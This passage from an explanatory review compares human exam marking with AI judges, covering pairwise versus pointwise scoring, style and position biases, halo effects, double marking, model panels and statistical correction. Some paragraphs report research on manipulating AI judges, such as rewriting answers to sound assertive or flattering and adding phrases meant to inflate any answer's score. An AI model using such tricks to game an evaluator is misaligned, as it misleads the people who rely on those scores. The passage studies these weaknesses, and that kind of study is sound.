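| More marks from questions that test "good chemistry" | 0.64 | 1.6 | 65% |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | 0.54 | 1.4 | 63% |
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 0.42 | 1.1 | 60% |

The effect of better English was not quite statistically significant. The examiners' overall ranking still had a correlation of 0.95 with the marks, so these features mattered mainly between scripts of similar quality.

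The preference for wrong answers over blanks is the most worrying result, because wrong answers and blanks both earn no marks under the mark scheme. In written comments after the ranking, two examiners said that blanks gave a worse impression, and two suggested the opposite. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* reports that judges in other trials also used missing answers to tell scripts apart, but seldom mentioned superficial features. The judges may not have noticed such features, or may not have wanted to admit to using them.

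The experiment doesn't show that comparison caused these preferences, because the examiners were also judging whole scripts instead of marking question by question with the mark scheme. Examiners who gave each script a single overall mark might have shown the same preferences. To separate the two explanations, another group of examiners would have to score the same versions one at a time on overall impression.

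### Do AI judges change their minds more often when they compare?

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with AI judges, using older models and two sets of answers. The first set had 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer looked good but failed to follow the instructions. The second had 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice.

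| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored alone | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scoring each answer alone worked better on the misleading pairs, and comparing worked better on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain part of this reversal. For the misleading pairs, the researchers weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives fractional scores that rarely tie. For the ordinary pairs, they used the judge's plain score, which is more likely to tie.

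The judges often chose a misleading answer even when they had identified its flaw. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its choices and read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. Of these, 64 correctly described the misleading answer's flaw.

They then had judges analyse each answer in a separate call before comparing the two. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%. When it wrote the two analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 69%. This suggests that seeing the rival answer distorted the analysis. But analysing the answers separately rather than together made no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, and it slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

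Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of style more directly. Four open-weight models judged pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, and in about 9% when they scored each alone. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

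A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never switch, so a low rate of switching isn't enough to show that a judge is good. Tripathi and colleagues also measured accuracy, using answers that a computer could check against formatting instructions. When they made the worse answer more assertive, pointwise accuracy hardly changed, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. This is the best evidence that comparison itself can make judges more vulnerable to style.

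Comparing answers can make judges less vulnerable to some kinds of manipulation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites research in which pairwise judges were better than judges scoring each answer alone at resisting phrases designed to raise the score of any answer.

Newer models still have biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median AI judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, averaged over 12 bias tests. GPT-4o changed 8.7. We can't tell from these averages whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise judging has narrowed.

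### When a tie hides a real difference

The case for comparison is that separate scores are often too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it tied the two answers 59.8% of the time when scoring them separately and 3.9% of the time when comparing them directly. If a tie counts as half right, separate scoring was 60.5% accurate and direct comparison was 80.6% accurate.

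Scoring each answer alone, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues, however, found that when two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85–93% of cases, as they should have, while comparisons tied in only 2–7%. A tie alone doesn't show whether two answers are equally good or the scale is too coarse to separate them.

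A stronger model may not use the scale better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models judge descriptions of a simulated lander. The stronger model ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many of them a 0 or a 9. In half of the pairs from the same group, it gave both descriptions the same score.

Forcing a choice can also make a trivial difference look important. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small models repeatedly compared answers whose average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. About 14% of verdicts differed from the one the same model gave most often for that question. The order of the answers varied between trials, so position bias probably caused some of this, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts inconsistent verdicts on such close pairs even without it. A single verdict is therefore not proof that the winner was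 clearly better.

Pointwise scores can also depend on the order in which the rubric lists its options, and they can rise or fall overall when a company updates the model. If an update makes a pairwise judge stricter towards both answers, it can still choose the same winner.

### Lawyers and AI judges on the same work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with people and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, 51 practising lawyers either scored answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs.

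When lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with a rubric, they gave that one the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing took a median of 1.9 minutes and rubric scoring took 4.7. All eight AI judges also recovered the intended order more accurately by comparing than by scoring.

But the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker answers so that they were longer than the better ones, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applies to all the comparisons, removing it would reduce the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubric's 54.2%. This adjustment may be too large, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often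 both longer and better.

The rubrics may also have been poor measures of the intended quality. Some deducted points for faults, and when GPT-5.4 was the judge, these deductions cancelled out the extra points better answers earned. Removing them made its rubric scores much more accurate. *SoK* reports that on American law exams, a pairwise judge with the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading, but no better, so comparison may add little when the rubric already describes good work well.

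### The choice of comparison answer

Comparing every pair in a class of 30 essays takes 435 calls to the AI judge, or 870 to cover both orders. To reduce the number of calls, developers often compare every answer with one fixed answer, called an anchor.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the anchor matters. Suppose the phone essay has a strength of 1 and the classmate's essay 0. Against an anchor of strength 0.5, they would win 62% and 38% of the time, a difference that is easy to detect. Against a much stronger anchor, at 5, they would win 1.8% and 0.7%, and a developer would need thousands of comparisons to detect the difference.

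In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they tried 22 models as anchors. They correlated each anchor's ranking with one based on all possible pairs of models, where 1 means the same order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.957 for a middling anchor, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the strongest model, o3. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not be used to rank the others. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

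When a judge sees three answers together, the third can also change which of the other two it prefers. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The preference between A and B reversed in 7–17% of cases. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this effect, because it makes the odds between A and B depend only on the strengths of those two answers.

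The direction of the shift is hard to predict. People tend to favour an option more when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates. But in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), where a model chose between category labels, adding a label similar to the wrong one reduced support for the wrong one. The log-odds moved towards the correct label by 0.099, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it over the wrong one to about 52.5%. The tasks are too different to say which result would apply to essays.

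### Which method suits which task?

Scoring each answer alone is better supported when the judge has to check specific requirements, such as whether an answer follows instructions. It is also safer when writers may have adjusted their style to please the judge. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive, and those chatbots rose much further in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on separate scores. Student grades also need an absolute scale, which comparisons can't provide unless they include essays of known standard.

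Pairwise judging has better support for ranking ordinary work by overall quality, especially when a rubric can't describe that quality well. *SoK* cites better results for pairwise judging on essays. In *LCES* (2025), an AI judge compares pairs of essays in both orders, and a second model is trained to turn the results into scores. An occasional wrong verdict on a close pair does little harm to the ranking.

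The advantage of comparison is less clear when the judge must pick the best of several answers. GPT-5's large gain from comparison was on pairs. In a small trial that had GPT-5 choose the best of four answers and also counted the cost of the extra calls, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer alone.

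## Which remedies tried on human raters also work on AI judges?

Separating judgments, so that one mark can't influence another, is the best-supported remedy for both human raters and AI judges. Averaging several marks reduces errors that differ from mark to mark, but leaves any error the marks share. Warning human raters about these effects has had mixed results, and similar instructions have done little for AI judges.

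### Attempts to remove the contrast effect

Hughes, Keeling and Tuck spent several years trying to stop good or poor essays from affecting the marks of the essays that followed. Meadows and Billington describe three experiments.

In 1980, the researchers compared holistic with analytic marking. They expected analytic marking to resist contrast better because its weights are fixed, but both methods were equally susceptible, perhaps because contrast affects every feature. After five excellent essays, the phone essay's style, ideas and grammar may all look a little weak, and three low marks add up to a low total.

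A 1983 study compared three groups of markers. One group was warned that surrounding essays can influence a mark, and also sorted the essays by quality before rereading and grading them. Another group received only the warning, and the third had no warning and did no sorting. The surrounding essays influenced all three groups to about the same extent. Sorting may have failed because the markers had already compared each essay with its neighbours while sorting.

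In 1984, Hughes and Keeling gave markers model essays to refer to, but the effect persisted. They said models might help more in subjects where markers check facts. They concluded that examiners may have to accept the effect as part of essay marking where written expression is the main concern.

These results suggest that the remedies don't eliminate contrast effects, but Meadows and Billington don't give sample sizes or effect sizes, so the experiments may have missed a small improvement. Zhao and colleagues also note that the raters in these early experiments were mostly novices. Examiners might make better use of a model essay.

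Examiners meet to discuss sample scripts before they start marking, but work by Pinot de Moira, cited by Meadows and Billington, suggests that these meetings don't give them a sense of the full range of scripts. Spear also doubted that reading a few pieces of work in advance would protect the first ones marked.

### When does a warning help?

A warning helped in an experiment on spelling. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021), 51 trainee teachers marked four essays by school students learning English. Each essay had two versions, with either one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words. The extra errors lowered scores on almost every scale, including those on which spelling should not have counted. In a second study, trainee teachers who learned about this problem beforehand gave less biased scores.

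The results may differ from those of the contrast experiments because a rater can see a spelling error, deduct marks for it on the spelling scale, and then try to ignore it when scoring the argument. But a rater who gives the phone essay 10 after five excellent essays doesn't know that it would otherwise have received 11. Russell and Tao's successful training on the print penalty also concerned something raters could see.

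If AI judges work the same way, telling them to ignore formatting should work better than telling them to ignore order. The evidence so far fits the prediction about order. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the scores in a rubric, the bias hardly changed. Xie and Alanwar stated in their prompt that each answer was graded independently, but the other answers still affected the results.

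The part about visible features is more doubtful. An answer's language is at least as obvious as a heading, yet judges choosing between answers in English and another language mostly favoured English despite instructions to ignore the language. A direct test could use Soumik's pairs of formatted and plain answers, with and without an instruction to disregard formatting. It should also include pairs in which the formatted answer is better, because a judge that overcorrects would choose the plain answer there too.

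### Scored examples

Developers can give an AI judge the equivalent of model essays by including several essays in the prompt, along with the scores people gave them. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 55 scripts, each containing five short essays about physics. Students wrote some of the scripts and AI models wrote the others. Five people marked each script out of 100.

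Five AI models then marked the scripts under three conditions: with no guidance, with the human markers' mark scheme, and with the mark scheme plus five scored scripts ranging from weak to strong. The researchers averaged the five models' marks to produce a committee mark. The error in the table is the average distance from the mean human mark, except in the first row, where it is the average distance between two human markers.

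| Markers | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| AI, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| AI, mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| AI, mark scheme and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples cut the committee's error from about 13 marks to 3, but they didn't improve its ranking of the scripts. The mark scheme alone made little difference to either.

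An error of 3 marks sounds excellent, since two human markers differed by nearly 7. But a program that gave every script 66 without reading it would probably have done at least as well. The human markers hardly agreed on which scripts were better, so most of the variation in their marks was noise. Averaging five such marks reduces the standard deviation from 6.1 to about

6.1 / √5 = 2.7

If those averages follow a bell curve, always giving a mark of 66 would be off by only about 2 marks on average. The models could therefore have reduced their error just by learning from the examples that most marks are in the 60s.

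The ranking result is not strong evidence against the models either. The human markers' rank correlation with each other was only 0.05, so there was no dependable order for the models to reproduce. By the usual formula for unreliable measurements, even a judge that scored every script at its true quality would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of these five markers. Repeating the experiment with essays that markers agree on would show whether examples help a judge tell good work from bad.

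Examples corrected the models' harshness, which matters when there is a pass mark. Yeadon and colleagues didn't test whether examples also reduce contrast effects in AI judges. The nearest evidence is that worked reference points reduced position bias in Xu and colleagues' rubrics.

Scored examples could also cause contrast or assimilation, because they act as neighbouring essays. But if the judge marks each essay in a fresh call with the same examples, every essay has the same neighbours. Any remaining effect would mostly raise or lower all the scores together, which is easier to correct.

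### Separate markers for separate questions

English exam boards can scan a script, split it by question and send each answer to a different examiner, so that a strong first answer can't influence the mark for the second. Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014) reviews the evidence, most of which comes from a few studies.

In the most direct test, by Black and Curcin, 12 examiners marked the same 50 scripts twice. Half the examiners marked whole scripts first and then marked question by question, and the rest did the reverse. With whole scripts, an examiner's impression of a student's earlier answers seemed to affect later marks. This halo effect and the most extreme grading errors disappeared when examiners marked question by question, but students were no more likely to get the correct grade.

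The examiners thought separate marking made them more consistent but also more bored. Ofqual doubts the gain in consistency because Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly students' marks on different questions correlate, was slightly lower for separate marking (0.752) than for whole scripts (0.795). But a halo effect also raises that correlation, so removing it should lower alpha even if the marking improves.

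Ofqual also describes a study of two A-level geography papers that switched to separate marking and then back. Reliability appeared to improve under separate marking, particularly for the strongest students. The switch back makes it less likely that a general trend caused the improvement, although different students took the papers each year.

Marking each question separately doesn't remove contrast between students, because an examiner who marks one question for hundreds of students still reads the answers one after another. A student's answers to different questions will have different neighbours, so the contrast effects partly cancel out over the whole paper, but this can't happen in an examination with a single essay.

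The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is a separate call for each criterion. Sunkavalli tested this on six low-cost models that scored Brazilian essays for five skills. The study measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's marks for different skills, after removing what the essay's overall quality would explain. The median across judges fell from 0.31 with a single call to 0.16 with separate calls, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

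Halo vanished for Black and Curcin's examiners but not for the AI judge, perhaps partly because the judge still saw the whole essay. An examiner who marks only question 2 can't be influenced by the answer to question 1, but the phone essay's grammar can still affect the score a model gives for argument.

People and AI judges show a similar degree of halo. In another check, Sunkavalli compared AI judges with trained raters on two sets of American school essays and found no sign that the AI judges were worse. The median AI judge's halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

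### What random order and double marking average out

Marking essays in random order stops the same students' essays from always having unfavourable neighbours, but it doesn't stop neighbours from affecting scores. Zhao and colleagues found assimilation in the Chinese examination even though its essays were in random order.

Double marking reduces the role of luck because the two raters read the essay in different piles. If the neighbouring essays in one pile lower the phone essay's score by a point and those in the other have no effect, the average falls by half a point. Such a small shift would seldom have led the Chinese examination to call in a third rater.

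The limits of averaging are easy to calculate. Suppose each rater's error has two parts: a bias b that all raters share, and random variation with a standard deviation s. The average of n independent marks has the same bias, b, but the random part shrinks to

s / √n

Suppose messy handwriting makes every rater score the phone essay 1 point too low, and their marks also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging two raters' marks reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, and averaging four reduces it to 1, but the handwriting bias stays at 1 point however many raters there are.

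Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) found large gains in older studies. In an experiment that Head reported in 1966, four teachers marked biology essays from 290 scripts. The correlation between individual teachers' marks was 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when Head compared averages from pairs of teachers. For two markers, the standard formula is

new correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.64 between single markers, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.78 for the average of two. Head's figure may be higher because some of the pairs had a teacher in common. Lucas found in 1971 that adding a second marker improved reliability more than adding a third or fourth did.

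More recent studies found smaller gains. Black analysed 512,224 marks from live examinations in six subjects and found that double marking would make only a small difference. Black studied marks for individual questions, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used whole scripts or long essays. Markers probably agree more on short questions, so there is less to improve. If their correlation is 0.95, the formula predicts that a second marker will raise it to only 0.97.

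In a 2005 study of 100 scripts, Fearnley found that deliberately pairing a harsh examiner with a lenient one worked no better than pairing examiners at random. Random pairing significantly improved agreement with the senior examiner for at most a quarter of the examiners.

### Repeated calls and panels of models

A developer can get several marks for an essay by running the same model more than once or by using different models. The first method is like having one rater mark the essay repeatedly, except that the model has no access to its earlier marks.

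In Sunkavalli's data, repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate. The variances Sunkavalli reports imply a standard deviation of about 43 points on the 1,000-point scale between calls by the same judge for the same essay. Averaging three calls would reduce this to 25. But more calls to the same judge don't reduce the differences in judges' general severity, which had a standard deviation of about 64 points, or their disagreements about particular essays, which had one of about 59.

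Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, one judge gave the same scores every time, so further calls would have added nothing. Repeated calls didn't bring accuracy up to the human standard. The best judge's error was smaller than the difference between two trained raters on only one of four sets of American essays.

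Cox raised a similar objection to multiple marking in 1967, calling it a way to get "the same mark every time" without greater agreement about an essay's value. According to Ofqual, Pilliner replied that the objection holds only if markers are very consistent with themselves and strongly disagree with each other. That reply supports panels of reasonably similar examiners but not repeated calls to one AI judge, because Sunkavalli's judges were consistent with themselves and still differed widely in severity.

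A panel of different models is closer to real double marking and can average out the models' individual quirks, but not the faults they share. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the Brazilian essays lower than human raters did, so averaging all 12 would still give scores about 88 points too low.

Yeadon and colleagues found only small benefits from using a committee of AI models. On 771 university physics questions, the committee's average error was 21.6% of the available marks, slightly worse than the 20.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone. When they deliberately gave the models wrong solutions to school and textbook questions, the committee's error rose from 12.7% to 31.6%. Every model gave zero marks to five correct answers.

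A majority vote can strengthen a preference that the judges share. Soumik's five judges chose the formatted answer 79% of the time on average. If their verdicts were independent, a majority would choose it about 95% of the time. A panel would reduce position bias only if its members favoured different positions.

Disagreement between the models in a panel may still help people decide what to check. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers the models disagreed on most contained 59% of the committee's total error. If people marked those answers correctly, the average error on the rest would fall to 6.5%. For essays, checking the scripts the models disagreed on most would have caught less error than checking scripts at random. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that an essay's mark is right, although the unreliable human marks make this result hard to interpret.

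### Correcting the scores afterwards

Statistical correction adjusts the scores after the essays have been marked. *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics* (Braun and Wainer, 1989) describes a way to adjust readers' ratings in the American Advanced Placement examinations so that final grades depend less on who read an essay and when.

The simplest adjustment of this kind relies on distributing essays at random. If every rater gets a random sample each day, their averages should be about the same. If the overall average is 11 but one rater averages 10 on Friday, the board can add a point to that rater's Friday scores. This corrects severity and slow drift, but not the influence of particular neighbouring essays.

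Boards can't rely on training to replace such adjustments. In a 1996 study described by Meadows and Billington, judges still differed significantly in severity after a three-hour session on the rating criteria. Adjustments also have to account for changes in severity during marking. Lunz and Stahl found such changes in two of three examinations, over marking periods of one to four days. They used a Rasch model, which estimates candidates' ability and raters' severity on a common scale, to remove these changes from the results.

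Correcting for neighbouring essays is riskier. Zhao and colleagues estimated that an essay gained 0.59 points on average after four high scores rather than one. A board could subtract 0.59 points from the scores of such essays, but the effect varied widely between raters. The least affected rater, with a weight of 0.06, would have added only 0.02 points, so the correction would leave that rater's score 0.57 points too low. The most affected rater, with a weight of 4.5, would have added about 1.5 points, and most of that would remain after the correction. Some of the average gain may also be drift, which the board might already have corrected.

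Severity is easier to correct in AI judges than in human raters because AI judges can rescore the same essays at any time. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on a small sample of essays and subtracted the average difference from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of 10 essays and to 160 with 100. Stretching or compressing the scale as well reduced the error to 154, though the difference from 160 may be due to chance.

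These corrections don't make a judge safe to use alone. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest low-cost judge wrongly failed 56% of the whole sample. Correction with 100 essays reduced this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all results were still wrong. The human scores were not perfect either, because the data contained only one set per essay.

A correction can stop working when a company updates the model. In Sunkavalli's data, the largest drop in scores after an update would have looked like a sudden decline in students' writing, but recalibrating the new version on 100 essays removed the drop on average. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100.

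Adding or subtracting the same number of points from every score can't fix a judge that scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Sunkavalli found this pattern on two of the four American essay sets and the reverse on another. Corrections for position and formatting, such as style control, can fail for a similar reason.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "untested" means only that none of the studies discussed here tested the remedy for that purpose. The last column rates the evidence, not how well the remedy works.

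| Remedy | Result in human raters | Result in AI judges | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic marking | Contrast remained | Effect on contrast untested | Weak for people |
| Warning or instruction | Contrast remained, but spelling had less influence on other scores | Little effect on order; effect on formatting untested | Moderate for both |
| Sorting before grading | Contrast remained | Untested | Weak for people |
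| Model or scored essays | Contrast remained | Harshness fell, ranking didn't improve; effect on contrast untested | Moderate for harshness, weak for ranking |
| Random order | Made neighbours a matter of luck; assimilation remained | Averaging over several orders reduced position effects but only partly stabilised batches | Strong for people, moderate for AI |
| Separate markers or calls | Halo disappeared, but grades were no more accurate | Halo halved | Moderate for both |
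| Double marking or panels | Large gains in older studies, small ones recently | Little gain over the best model; shared errors remained | Strong for people, moderate for AI |
| Repeated marks from the same rater or model | Untested as a remedy | More stable, but no more accurate | Strong for AI |
| Statistical correction | Can adjust for severity, but must follow changes over time | Reduced error, but many pass or fail results were still wrong | Moderate for both |
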